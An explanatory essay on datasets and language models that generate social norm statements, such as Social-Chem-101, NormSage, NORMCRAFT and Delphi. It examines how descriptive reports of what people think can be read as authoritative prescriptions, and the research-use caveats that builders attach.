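# Machine-generated social norms: the risk that they are taken as authoritative, and what human validation, stated provenance and research-only terms can do about it

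## What machine-generated norm statements are and how they are made

A social norm is an unwritten rule that the members of a group expect one another to follow. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of whether norms can arise among language-model agents, gives queuing, splitting bills and speaking quietly in public as everyday examples. Nobody enacts such rules, but people who break them face disapproval, a worse reputation, or others' refusal to deal with them.

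A norm statement puts a social rule into words, such as "it is rude to run a blender at 5am". Until recently, nearly all such statements came from people, including parents, advice columnists and etiquette writers. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, can now write them in large numbers and for almost any situation. A norm-generation model is a language model trained or prompted to write norm statements. The worry is that a person will take its output as settling what is expected or right, without asking whose view it is. This might be called an authoritative reading.

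### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says it is rude to run a blender at 5am may mean that hardly anyone does it, that people, especially the neighbours, disapprove of it, or that one ought not to do it. The first two claims are descriptive because they are about what a group does or thinks. Counting how many people do it would test the first, and a survey of attitudes would test the second. The third claim is prescriptive because it is about what someone ought to do. Neither the count nor the survey would establish it, since whole populations have done, and approved of, things that were wrong.

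In *CAN MACHINES LEARN MORALITY?*, the paper on a moral-judgement model called Delphi, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference with two sentences. "People think abandoning babies is bad" is descriptive, and "Abandoning babies is bad" is prescriptive. People often leave out "people think" in ordinary English, which turns a report that a survey could refute into a moral judgement that can't be tested that way.

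The word "normative" adds to the confusion, because philosophers use it for what one ought to do, while social scientists also use it for what most people in a population do. Jiang and colleagues give the example of smoking in enclosed spaces, which was harmful even when it was statistically normative across much of the world. Citing Bicchieri, they add that people are more willing to say one should avoid an action when they believe most others try to avoid it. A purely descriptive sentence can therefore still change a reader's view of what one ought to do.

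### Rules of thumb

In *SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) set the form that many later systems adopted. Their "rule of thumb" joins a judgement ("it is rude") to an action ("running a blender at 5am"). They gathered 104,000 one-line situations: titles of posts from two Reddit forums where people confess things or ask whether they behaved badly, sentences from a collection of short everyday stories, and headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. Crowd workers read a situation and wrote one to five rules that it brought to mind. The resulting dataset, Social-Chem-101, holds 292,000 rules averaging ten words each.

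One situation can produce conflicting rules. For "punching a friend who stole from me", the rules are that injuring a person is unacceptable, that people should not steal, that betraying a friend is bad, and that wanting revenge is OK. Together, the four rules show that the case is messy, but a reader who sees only one could take it as a verdict on the whole situation.

The instructions to the workers explain much of how these sentences sound. Forbes and colleagues define a rule of thumb as descriptive, a record of what a culture expects. But they told workers to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as if to a five-year-old, and adults usually teach young children by telling them how to behave, not by reporting what most people think. The instructions also required each rule to make sense without the situation behind it, so workers deliberately left those circumstances out. This was technically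 sound, since a rule tied to one incident does not carry over to new cases.

Much of what the sentence leaves out comes back in the labels. Workers broke each rule down along 12 dimensions, which together come to more than 4.5 million annotations. Three of these bear directly on the gap between description and prescription:

- Cultural pressure. Workers recorded how much pressure they, or people they knew, felt about the action, on five steps from strong pressure against it to strong pressure for it.
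- Assumed legality. Workers judged whether the action was legal where they lived, illegal, or illegal but tolerated.
- Anticipated agreement. Workers estimated what share of people would agree with the rule, in bands from under 1% to over 90%.

The agreement label turns a rule back into a claim about what people think, with a rough figure for how many think it. (Forbes and colleagues file legality under prescriptive norms, although a worker's belief about the local law is a descriptive claim like the others.) The agreement figure is a guess, because workers estimated other people's opinions and no one polled those people. The label is best read as a fairly narrow group's impression of what others think. Of the 137 workers, 89% were white and 94% had spent ten years or more in the United States. When 50 workers each labelled the same 400 rules, women and city dwellers tended to estimate somewhat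 higher agreement than others did.

Forbes and colleagues then trained several language models on the collection, under the name Neural Norm Transformer. Each training example joins a situation *s*, a rule *r* and the rule's labels *b* into a string, which the model learns to continue. Given only a situation, the trained model picks likely labels and writes a rule to match, sampling from p(*r*, *b* | *s*). Given a situation and a chosen set of labels, it samples from p(*r* | *s*, *b*), so a user can ask for a rule about fairness that nearly everyone would accept, for example.

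In 2020, the largest model, a version of GPT-2, could already write plausible rules. When it had to follow chosen labels, human judges rated its rules 2.65 for relevance on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.20 for rules picked at random. It was less successful at following the labels. On a measure where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.79 for the moral theme of the rule but 0.38 for how many people would agree with it. The model therefore had poor control over the property that would have helped readers judge how far to trust a rule.

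### From a conversation to a database

People wrote every rule in the training data for Social-Chem-101. For *NORMSAGE*, Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022) instead prompted GPT-3, a general language model of the time, to find norms in conversations, because they wanted to cover more cultures than American Reddit offers. Their material included scripts of television series and films, some recorded negotiations, and a large body of Chinese text messages, phone calls and online videos. They split all of it into stretches of five lines.

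One excerpt of dialogue comes from *Citizen Khan*, a sitcom about a Pakistani family in Britain. Dave, a property manager, tells Mr Khan that the place is definitely booked. Mr Khan asks whether Dave knows who he is, and says he is a community leader and the next president of a local Pakistani business association. Dave says he is sorry. Mr Khan demands to speak to the proper manager, and Dave answers that he is the property manager. Fung and colleagues print this norm beside the exchange: "It's important to listen to others and give them a chance to speak." Such a norm goes through four steps before it enters the database.

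In the discovery step, the researchers send GPT-3 a short description of the material, the five lines, and a question asking which norms are involved. If a show has a Wikipedia summary, they first use another prompt to extract each character's national culture from it, so that GPT-3 can attach a culture to the norm. GPT-3 returns the norms in English even when the conversation was in Chinese.

**Correctness.** A new prompt contains the candidate sentence and asks whether it is a "correct/acceptable social norm", yes or no, with an explanation. The researchers ignore the bare answer and look at the probability that GPT-3 gives to each word:

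score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

They discard anything below 0.7. Suppose GPT-3 gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20. The score is 0.75 and the sentence stays.

The slash in that question joins two judgments, whether people in some group hold the norm (*correct*) and whether they should (*acceptable*). A single yes covers both. The prompt also leaves out the conversation and names no culture unless the norm itself does, so GPT-3 has to judge whether "It's important to listen to others" is correct without being told which group it applies to.

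**Grounding.** Another prompt puts the conversation and the norm together and asks whether the conversation entails the norm, contradicts it, or has nothing to do with it. Here the score is

score = (P(entails) + P(contradicts)) / (P(entails) + P(contradicts) + P(irrelevant))

and the cut-off is 0.6. A breach therefore counts as much as an observance. GPT-3's verdict on the Khan exchange is "contradicts", with the explanation that Mr Khan is neither listening to Dave nor letting him speak. With probabilities of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35 for the three answers, the score would be 0.65, enough to pass.

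To remove near-duplicates, a program converts each new sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares it with every norm already stored. The researchers discard the sentence if its similarity to any stored norm exceeds 0.95 (identical sentences score 1).

Over 20,500 norms remained, 1,250 of them specific to a culture. The discovery step took an average of 8.6 seconds per conversation. No person needed to write or approve any of the sentences, and the same model produced and graded each candidate.

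### What drops out on the way

Nobody in the Khan exchange states the norm. Mr Khan does not hold it, or at least does not act on it, and Dave never appeals to it. GPT-3 produced it from what it had learned in training, prompted by the five lines. A scriptwriter wrote those lines for a comic character whose pomposity is the joke. The finished sentence shows none of this and names no speaker, so it reads as if everyone shared the view.

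The procedure also leaves out the setting. It turns a dispute over a booking, between a man who thinks he is important and an employee who cannot help him, into a rule for all conversations. It leaves out the disagreement about norms as well. Mr Khan plainly acts on a rule of his own, something like *a man of my standing deals with the person in charge*, and in some places many people would side with him. The procedure has no way to record this, so he appears only as someone who violates the norm.

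A less obvious loss comes from removing duplicates, which discards the number of conversations that yielded each norm. That count was the closest thing in the procedure to evidence of how widespread a norm is. If forty conversations yield one norm and one conversation yields another, the store keeps a single entry for each.

The database also records different kinds of claims as norms. One entry, that Americans commonly eat a light lunch, describes a practice. Another, that Indians consider it polite to offer guests food even if they decline, describes what people approve of, and its source is a film about an American salesman sent to India. A third, "It's important to listen to others", names no group and sounds like an instruction.

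Fung and colleagues keep GPT-3's explanations with the norms, so a user who opens the full record can partly see where a norm came from. That record is the norm's provenance, and people who copy the norm into a slide, a prompt or a training set will usually leave the record out.

### Asking the model directly

In *Multi-Cultural Norm Base*, Pham, Qu and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT generate norms directly, without a conversation to draw them from. They described situations by ten social factors, including culture, place, topic, formality, and the speakers' ages and relative power. A situation might be a formal apology between an elder and a junior in a hotel in China. They gave ChatGPT each combination that passed a plausibility filter, along with templates of the form "In [X] culture, it is good to do action [Y]". Then they removed near-duplicates at the same 0.95 cut-off and had ChatGPT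 check its own output with a cut-off of 0.85.

Pham and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate 155,929 norms for six cultures, several times the size of NormSage's store. At the generation step, none of the norms was drawn from a record of human conduct, even that of a scripted character. They are descriptive claims about groups such as Afghans or Canadians, and the only evidence for them is what ChatGPT absorbed in training. Pham and colleagues also found that ChatGPT could not use all the factors it was given and that the norms were often too general, so a setting included in the prompt may not be reflected in the resulting norm.

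By 2026, norm writing had become a routine step in larger projects. Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026) built *NORMVIZ* to test whether AI systems can recognise norms from 16 countries in pictures. They took descriptions of customs from existing collections and had GPT-4o, a general model, rewrite each one as a pair of sentences. For example, "chopsticks should not be anchored in food" became "anchoring chopsticks in food is considered disrespectful". They say the rewording preserves the meaning, and for their purpose it does, because an illustrator could work from either version. But it turns a prescription into a report of disapproval, which is the reverse of the change in the pair about abandoning babies.

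*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) presents the most careful recent method, which uses two models. A norm generator takes the user's question and produces up to three norm statements. A separate, unmodified model then receives the question and the norms and produces the answer. In the paper's opening example, a user asks for advice about sunscreen, the generator adds a local expectation about clothing, and the answer covers both sunscreen and clothes.

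The generator is a small open model with nine billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 1,290 examples built from 610 norms across 124 countries and regions. For 270 norms, they used only a scene in which someone breaks the norm. For the other 340, they had a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, write three scenes in which a person has yet to act, follows the norm, or breaks it. The target output states the same underlying norm for all three scenes, so the generator learns to distinguish what people in a scene are doing from what their group expects of them. Training took 37 minutes on a single graphics processor.

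Zhang and colleagues' prompts seem intended to fix problems with the rule of thumb. Forbes and colleagues had required a judgement in every rule, but Zhang and colleagues tell the generator not to judge whether conduct is acceptable, and to keep the group, setting, time, frequency and exceptions attached to each statement. When Claude wrote the explanations of how a scene departs from a norm, it was instructed to avoid words such as "wrong", "rude" and "offensive", and to call a practice "common" or "expected" only if the source had done so. If a question names no country, the generator is instructed to give two or three norms from different cultures, each worded as a possibility.

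These measures restore the setting and some of the disagreement between cultures, but not the disagreement within a culture. Zhang and colleagues warn that such guidance can make a country look uniform. Careful scoping also doesn't make a statement true. The 610 norms came from an earlier collection, and the prompts for building the training data instructed Claude to treat them as fixed and not to check them.

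A specially trained generator may not be necessary, since anyone with access to a good chatbot can already produce norm statements of about the same quality. Zhang and colleagues also had general models write norms from instructions alone, and tested the results on 483 cultural questions. Without any norms, 52.4% of the final answers contained at least one claim matching the reference norm. This rose to 76.8% with norms from the trained generator and 84.3% with norms from Claude Opus 5.5. The trained generator did better than Opus on the share of claims in an answer that matched the reference, 53.2% against 49.4%. Its main advantage is probably that it is small enough for an organisation to run cheaply on its own machines.

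### Who meets the output

Designers of other systems encounter machine-generated norms most often. They use them as training data, as test questions, or as instructions to another model. Pham and colleagues, for example, trained a version of Llama 3, an open model, on the norms they had generated. Designers usually handle the norms in bulk, and someone working with 155,929 sentences will read very few of them.

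Fung and colleagues describe NormSage as a tool for domain experts that would help with moderation. Its grounding step can flag a message that breaks a given norm, in which case a moderator sees the message, the norm and the label "contradicts". Fung and colleagues acknowledge that people could see automatically generated norms as "normative and authoritative", and they say that they do not intend theirs as a universally binding ethical system.

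Ordinary users may type a situation into a system like Delphi and get a judgement back, so they at least know that a machine has judged something. In an arrangement like NORMCRAFT's, they may not see the norm statement. For example, the generator writes a suitably qualified statement that people in a certain place expect certain clothing. Another model turns this into advice, and a user who asked about sunscreen reads a recommendation about what to wear.

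## The case for generating norms as descriptions, under conditions

The researchers who build norm-generation models know that people may take the output too seriously. They think the models are still worth building, as long as everyone treats the output as a description of what some people think and keeps to certain conditions. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, makes this case most fully. It appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 and is the journal version of the 2021 preprint on Delphi.

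### Why build such models

Software already makes choices with moral content when it screens résumés or drives cars, and millions of people ask chatbots for help with decisions. Jiang and colleagues think that regulation and human supervision can contain only part of the harm, given the speed and scale of these systems. A language model that nobody has taught any norms will still answer moral questions, sometimes alarmingly. When Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-3 for the preprint, it rated "exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child" as good and skipping work when sick as not good. On this view, refusing to build norm models would leave machines to make moral choices based on whatever they had absorbed from the web.

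This is a good argument for giving AI systems some grasp of norms, but a weaker one for showing norm statements to people, because a model can provide much of the benefit without anyone reading its output. Jiang and colleagues, for example, used Delphi to score candidate sentences for a story-writing program. The program kept the ones it rated most acceptable, and human judges rated the resulting stories higher for care and loyalty.

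Another argument is that a written norm exposes an assumption that would otherwise stay hidden. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) contains 38,000 exchanges in which a chatbot answered an opinion question from Reddit. Crowd workers wrote rules of thumb to explain what was right or wrong with each answer. When asked whether it ever smoked marijuana illegally, the chatbot replied that it smoked to relax and that this helped its anxiety. The reply conflicts with the rules that using harmful substances is bad and that breaking the law is wrong. It fits the rules that trying recreational drugs is okay and that people should be able to use any medical treatment that works. A reviewer can disagree with any of these rules because they are written as sentences, which isn't possible with a model's billions of numerical weights.

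The rules are the workers' interpretations of the reply. They don't show that the chatbot represents any such rule internally, and it may have produced the sentence only because people often write similar ones online. The best model that Ziems and colleagues trained to write these rules produced ones that were, on average, about as relevant as those written by people, yet nearly 28% of its rules were irrelevant to the exchange. Such a model will therefore invent some of the "assumptions" it appears to reveal.

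The argument most relevant to authority is that anyone who programs a machine with moral principles has to choose those principles. Jiang and colleagues wrote in the preprint that society has reached no consensus on them, and that it would not be appropriate for scientists alone to impose their own. They preferred to collect many people's judgements of simple, familiar cases and have a model learn the pattern. They also had a technical reason, which is that programs built from hand-written rules have tended to break down when the rules conflict. "Lying to protect my loved one's feelings", for example, sets the rule against lying against the rule against hurting people you love.

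### Rawls's procedure and Delphi's version of it

The model for this method is a procedure the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951. An investigator would present many people with moral situations, study their judgements, and look for patterns that most people shared, to filter out individual quirks and biases. A theorist would then state the patterns as general principles, which Rawls called "explications", and extend them to new cases. Rawls meant it mainly as a thought experiment and never carried it out.

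Jiang and colleagues like the procedure partly because it doesn't require anyone to settle what morality is. If there are objective moral truths, refining common sense may lead towards them, much as science grew out of ordinary perception. If morality is a human construction, the procedure still gives a coherent picture of what many people believe. But Delphi skips Rawls's step of stating the principles and extends the pattern directly to new cases, so there is no explication to examine.

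Jiang and colleagues took the judgements from four existing datasets, which they combined into the Commonsense Norm Bank. It holds 1.7 million examples, of which about 1.5 million come from Social-Chem-101, the collection of 292,000 rules of thumb. There are more examples than rules because the researchers made several examples from each rule. For instance, they took "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" and added the reversed claim that it is rude to do so, with the answer "no, it is kind". They also joined actions to different situations, turned statements into questions, and varied the spelling and punctuation. The 1.7 million training examples therefore come from a much smaller number of separate human judgements.

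The people who made those judgements were mainly educated white crowd workers in the United States. For yes-or-no questions, however, the label is supposed to record whether "general society" agrees. A reader would most need to know that a fairly narrow group's answers stand in for everyone's.

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on these examples, starting from an 11-billion-parameter model already trained to answer common-sense questions. Given a situation, Delphi returns a class (positive, negative, or up to the individual) and a few words of judgement. It can adjust its judgement to small changes in wording. For example, it returns "wrong" for killing a bear, "okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. On 259 situations that the researchers wrote to test this ability, Delphi was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for GPT-3's best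 result.

### What the 92.8% measures

Delphi's best-known result is 92.8% accuracy on 1,000 examples from the Norm Bank that it had not seen in training. Three crowd workers judged by majority vote whether each answer was plausible. A high score means that Delphi usually gives answers that such workers accept, but it cannot show that the answers are right. Jiang and colleagues also do not necessarily endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank they release.

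The comparisons with other models are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3 scored 60.2% with only the question and 82.8% with sample answers in its prompt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 79.4% and 79.5% without samples. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training alone is not enough for a model to predict human moral judgement fully. But Delphi, unlike the GPT models, had learned from a huge number of judgements from the same sources as the test. A few samples raised GPT-3's score by more than 22 points, so a good part of the gap between Delphi and the GPT models probably reflects familiarity with these workers and their way of answering.

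Another of their experiments complicates the comparison with a survey. A smaller version of the model reached 86.9% after training on a thousandth of the data, and the rest of the data added only about six points. Most of that performance must have come from the model's earlier training on web text. Nobody surveyed the people who wrote that text, or knows much about who they were. Delphi's answers are therefore best understood as a mixture of what the crowd workers thought and what the base model had learned from web text.

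### Where the description fails

Jiang and colleagues used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to test Delphi for prejudice. They combined 38 rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them. The error rate was zero for gender and sexual orientation and 6.07% for socio-economic groups, which included rich people as well as poor and homeless people.

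They then changed "have the right" to "should have the right", and the overall error rate fell to 0.2%. They think the original wording led Delphi to reflect the world as it is, where poor people often can't exercise their rights, and the new wording led it to reflect people's hopes. If so, some of the 1.3% may be accurate description. Jiang and colleagues still count every rejection as bias, on the stated assumption that all people should have all these rights. That assumption is reasonable but prescriptive, and they did not get it from a survey.

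Other failures are easier to classify. Delphi's answer to "performing genocide" was "wrong", but adding "if it creates jobs" changed the answer to "okay". Jiang and colleagues attribute this change to the harmless phrase, since creating jobs usually accompanies good actions. Delphi also rated practising the drums okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30, and torturing a cat okay "if others don't see it". It rated eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there consider it unclean.

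Calling Delphi descriptive does not excuse these answers, because they are false as descriptions. The crowd workers presumably did not approve of genocide for the sake of employment. Users see the same kind of short verdict whether it reflects the workers' views or an error triggered by the wording of the question. Anyone would notice the mistake about genocide, but an outsider asking about table manners in India probably would not notice a wrong answer.

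### Repairs that bring the researchers' judgement back

Rawls foresaw part of the problem in 1971, when he wrote that ethical theory must "work from both ends", with principles of justice correcting common judgements as well as the other way round. Jiang and colleagues agree and tried two repairs along these lines.

For a version called Delphi+, the researchers selected 78,131 questions that visitors had typed into Delphi's public website, many of them about race, gender or other identities. Crowd workers corrected Delphi's answers, and the questions and corrected answers were added to the training data. The error rate on the human-rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, and for socio-economic groups it fell from 6.07% to 2.02%. For religion it rose from 0.22% to 0.44%.

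The other repair, Delphi-Hybrid, adds explicit rules. Given "mass genocide for greater good", the system rephrases the sentence, splits it into parts, and collects Delphi's verdict on each version and part. It adds verdicts from rules such as "do not kill", which come from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality. It then marks the pairs of verdicts that contradict each other and chooses which verdicts to keep by maximising

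Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict *i* and 0 if it drops it. The weight wᵢ is 3 for Delphi's verdicts on the original sentence and its paraphrases, and 1 for its verdicts on the parts and for the rules. The second sum adds a point for each contradictory pair in which the system drops at least one verdict. The majority of the verdicts it keeps decides the answer. The hybrid rates the genocide example negative, whereas Delphi by itself had rated it neutral. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate on a set of difficult, morally charged questions and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. It also shows which verdicts led to an answer, which Delphi cannot do.

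Both repairs helped, but they weaken the claim that the method limits the researchers' discretion. Someone had to decide which questions to correct, which rules to include and how much weight to give them. Jiang and colleagues say that they used Gert's rules only to show that the approach was feasible and that other rules would also work, and they concede that complete neutrality may be impossible. The survey method does seem to reduce their discretion over ordinary matters such as phone calls and lawnmowers, but it does so much less where the crowd may share a prejudice or the model goes badly wrong. Treating the generated norms as authoritative would do the most harm in those cases.

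### How the claim narrowed

In the preprint, the researchers wrote that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time. In the journal version, they were more careful about whose judgements it predicts. They wrote that its predictions match the labels that crowd workers gave, and the abstract specifies "US participants". This is an improvement for readers of the paper, but Delphi's own answers did not change in the same way. It still answers "it's wrong" without mentioning any participants. Critics object that such an answer is prescriptive, whatever its makers intended.

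Jiang and colleagues also state in the journal version that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday ethical decisions. They leave it to theorists and society at large to debate whether a better system might one day give people direct ethical advice. "Not ready" suggests that a later system could be ready, but they don't say what level of accuracy, range of respondents or kind of public approval it would need.

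### The history of a caveat

Builders of other norm collections had already begun to attach a warning. Ziems and colleagues recognise in the ethics statement of the Moral Integrity Corpus that automatically generated ethical judgements "could be seen as normative and authoritative". They cite a critique of Delphi by Talat and colleagues, and say that Delphi produces universal judgements, whereas their own rules explain how some people might judge what a chatbot wrote.

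They support the warning with data. Each rule has a label for how severe it would be to break it, and another for the share of people worldwide who would agree with it. As in Social-Chem-101, the agreement label records workers' guesses. These workers were in the United States, and only a quarter of them leaned conservative. When Ziems and colleagues trained models to predict the label, they merged "nobody", "rare" and "controversial" into one class, so the models' predictions do not distinguish a rule that almost no one accepts from one that splits people evenly. The better model's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the workers' estimates, compared with 0.17 for human judges, which suggests that people have little idea how widely others share a moral rule.

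Fung and colleagues repeated the caveat almost word for word for NormSage, the system that extracts norms from conversations, and cited the Moral Integrity Corpus for it. They did not carry over the labels. A NormSage norm comes with GPT-3's estimate of whether it is "correct/acceptable", but no estimate of how many people hold it. Ziems and colleagues had said that their rules help explain assumptions that exist latently "in large language models". Fung and colleagues dropped the quoted words, which leaves it unclear whether the assumptions belong to the model, the speakers or the culture.

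Fung and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the norms may be stereotypes and that the system does not separate levels of culture, such as Cantonese and Chinese. A user who reads "in Chinese culture" therefore can't tell whether the evidence came from one region or from the whole country.

In *NORMBANK*, their next project after the Moral Integrity Corpus, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) took a different approach and tried to remove the language of judgement from the norms themselves. Their 155,000 norms classify behaviour as "expected", "okay" or "unexpected" under stated conditions. Drinking coffee in a café, for example, is expected of a customer but not of a barista at work. The researchers say the norms are descriptive rather than prescriptive and that nobody should use them for advice or personal guidance.

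Stating a norm with its conditions is clearly better than giving a bare rule of thumb. The neutral labels achieve less than they seem to, because the instructions to workers defined "expected" as either required by duty or very likely to happen. "Unexpected" likewise covers both forbidden and merely rare behaviour, so a reader cannot tell whether the behaviour would offend people or only surprise them.

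Ziems and colleagues also argue that a majority can agree on these norms because they concern observable expectations. Their own check gives this claim limited support, since outside raters marked only 55% of the human-written entries as fully correct. Some of the disagreement arose because raters did not know the customs. One worker, who probably knew the custom, had recorded that honouring one's ancestors is normal at Cambodian New Year. Another, who did not know it, marked the behaviour as unexpected.

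By 2026 the concern had shifted from how people might read a dataset to what they should be able to do about a norm. Zhang and colleagues, who built NORMCRAFT, warn that generated guidance may treat a common practice as an obligation. They want systems to present norms as "contextual expectations with limited applicability", and users to be able to explain their circumstances, contest a norm, and decline advice based on it. When a cultural expectation conflicts with what a user says they need, Zhang and colleagues want respect for the person's agency and protection from harm to guide the response.

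This is the most demanding of the statements. In the NormBank paper, Ziems and colleagues had already encouraged stakeholders to let the people affected by a norm control how it is audited. Zhang and colleagues would also let individual users object to a norm and reject advice based on it. But users can contest a norm only if they know about it, and NORMCRAFT's answer about sunscreen need not mention the norm behind its remark about clothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that the norm exists as text and can be inspected, but they did not test whether users would inspect it or object to it. Their scores measure how well answers match reference norms, which they say is different from community endorsement or benefit to users.

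Whoever uses the data or the model next must meet most of the conditions in these statements. Several would be expensive to meet, such as a new evaluation with the communities concerned, and none has a defined passing result.

| Project | Conditions | Left unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi, Jiang and colleagues | Research use only for the Norm Bank, on request; no use as an authoritative guide; continuing consultation with people from diverse cultures | What would make a later system ready to advise people, and who would decide |
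| Moral Integrity Corpus, Ziems and colleagues | Research use under a data agreement; no use as moral advice; domain experts to handle any later moderation | Who counts as an expert, and what to do when the rules for one reply conflict |
| NormSage, Fung and colleagues | Research use under a data agreement; experts to work with the system; open software for public auditing | Who will do the auditing, and how they should identify a stereotype |
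| NormBank, Ziems and colleagues | No advice or personal guidance; a new evaluation before production use in a new domain; auditing control for the people a norm affects | How those people would find the norm, and what happens if they disagree about it |
| NORMCRAFT, Zhang and colleagues | Limited, contextual wording; users able to contest or decline; evaluation with affected communities before deployment | Who speaks for a community, whether a successful objection changes the norm for later users, and how to settle conflicts between norms |

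## The case that a machine issuing moral judgements always prescribes

The conditions in that table rest on the assumption that a machine's statement about right and wrong can remain a description if people handle it properly. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) reject that assumption in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. The first version of their paper, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), argued that Delphi was a prescriptive system, whatever its makers called it. The published version extended the claim to any model built to generate moral judgements. The broader claim matters more because it would cover every chatbot that answers moral questions, but it is also harder to defend because a single model that only described moral views would refute it.

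### The argument

Their central argument has two premises and a conclusion. (Their word for "prescriptive" is "normative", in the philosophers' sense.)

1. A moral judgement ranks actions, or states of the world, by how they ought to be.
2. A model like Delphi returns a moral judgement for any situation that someone types in.
3. The model therefore prescribes, whatever its makers intend.

Talat and colleagues add that such a model "cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms", which is a separate claim about the model's effects. A prescription reinforces no norm if everyone ignores it, and an opinion poll may change how people behave even though it prescribes nothing. Experiments on readers could test this claim, but the argument above is about what the output means.

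Talat and colleagues find support in Jiang and colleagues' own description of Delphi. The Delphi preprint calls the training data a "moral textbook" for machines and suggests that Delphi can "reason about equity and inclusion". Talat and colleagues answer that descriptive models do not need textbooks and do not make decisions. In the first version of their paper, they also point out that the last of the preprint's four stages for a machine ethics system is "Judge". Delphi's website warned people not to use its outputs as advice for humans, but Talat and colleagues think this makes no difference because providing an ethical judgement is prescriptive "regardless of context".

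That phrase is too strong, because people can use "should" to report a rule without endorsing it when the setting makes clear whose rule it is. A guide outside a mosque who tells a visitor, "You should take off your shoes," may have no religion and no opinion about shoes, and both of them understand the sentence as a report of the rule in that building. Delphi's setting made it much less clear whose rule was meant, because a user typed a sentence into a box and got back a few words from a system named after an oracle.

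Talat and colleagues also hold that language models have no agency and no communicative intent, which creates a problem for their conclusion. If only an agent can prescribe, Delphi merely produces words that would be a prescription if a person said them. They could reply that a "no entry" sign has no intentions either and still directs drivers. But drivers obey the sign because they know an authority put it up, and Jiang and colleagues claim no such authority. The argument supports the more modest conclusion that a bare verdict has the form of a prescription and contains no indication that its makers meant anything else. This is enough to support most of Talat and colleagues' later claims.

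### The comparison with opinion surveys

Jiang and colleagues replied in a later version of the preprint by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981 and reports the dominant answers by country or region. The social scientists who run the survey would presumably insist that they don't endorse those answers, and Jiang and colleagues say readers can interpret Delphi's outputs in the same way. Anyone who thinks people should follow the dominant opinion needs a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues say they don't offer.

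The comparison shows that someone can report moral opinions without endorsing them. But it applies less well to Delphi, because a survey table gives the country, the year, the wording of the question and the share of people who chose each answer, and Delphi's answer includes none of these. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to read intentions into machine-generated language, and that systems like Delphi could become a moral authority. They rely on warnings, and on future policy and regulation, to prevent this.

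Delphi is closer to a survey just before it answers. Talat and colleagues describe the training data as pairs, each made up of a situation *s* and a person's judgement *j*. They presume that training minimises a quantity such as

−Σ log p(*jₙ* | *sₙ*)

which rewards the model for giving a high probability to the judgement that the person actually wrote. At best, they say, p(*j* | *s*) will resemble the spread of answers from a poll of the same population at the same time. Suppose the model gives "it's wrong" a probability of 0.55 and "it's okay" 0.45. If it returns the likelier answer, the user reads "it's wrong", and would read exactly the same words if the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05. Whatever description the model contains is in those probabilities, and the final step discards the part that would tell a reader how far people disagree.

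### Two people drinking coffee

The argument also assumes that the model's judgements are *moral*, and some of Talat and colleagues' own examples suggest otherwise. Delphi answered "you shouldn't" both to "drinking coffee if you're Mormon" and to drinking coffee if you're pregnant, which they take to reflect a religious prohibition in the first case and a health question in the second. It also answered "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which may be unpleasant or dangerous but is hardly unethical. Part of the trouble is the word "should", since the answer to "should I do my homework?" can depend on what I want, what I am trying to achieve, or what the rules require, and only the last of these could make it an ethical question.

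If "you shouldn't" is health advice, the premise about moral judgements doesn't cover it, but the advice is still prescriptive because it tells the pregnant woman what to do. She also can't tell from the words whether this is a doctor's advice, a church's rule or the disapproval of strangers.

The Mormon case supports Jiang and colleagues fairly well, because the question names the group, and a person of any religion or none could report that group's rule accurately. "If you're pregnant" identifies who is supposed to follow the rule, but not whose rule it is. In their first version, Talat and colleagues point out that the Delphi preprint marks the pregnancy answer as "approximately correct". Medical researchers disagree about moderate coffee drinking in pregnancy, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists advises moderation, not abstinence. "You shouldn't" may well be correct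 as a report of what many Americans think, but as medical advice it is stricter than the professional guidance. Calling it "correct" without saying which is meant can turn a description into a prescription without anyone deciding to do so.

In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues defend including both moral norms and social conventions by citing moral psychologists who argue that no coherent line separates the two. This may justify putting theft and table manners in the same dataset. It doesn't extend to medicine, because a clinical study could show that the pregnancy answer is wrong but has no bearing on what a church forbids.

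Delphi's answers sometimes differed from people's views even on matters of convention. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave it 16 short stories about behaviour that is odd but not immoral, such as covering a chicken Caesar salad in ketchup. People in an earlier study had given such behaviour an average rating of 0.2 on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. Delphi called 11 of the 16 "wrong".

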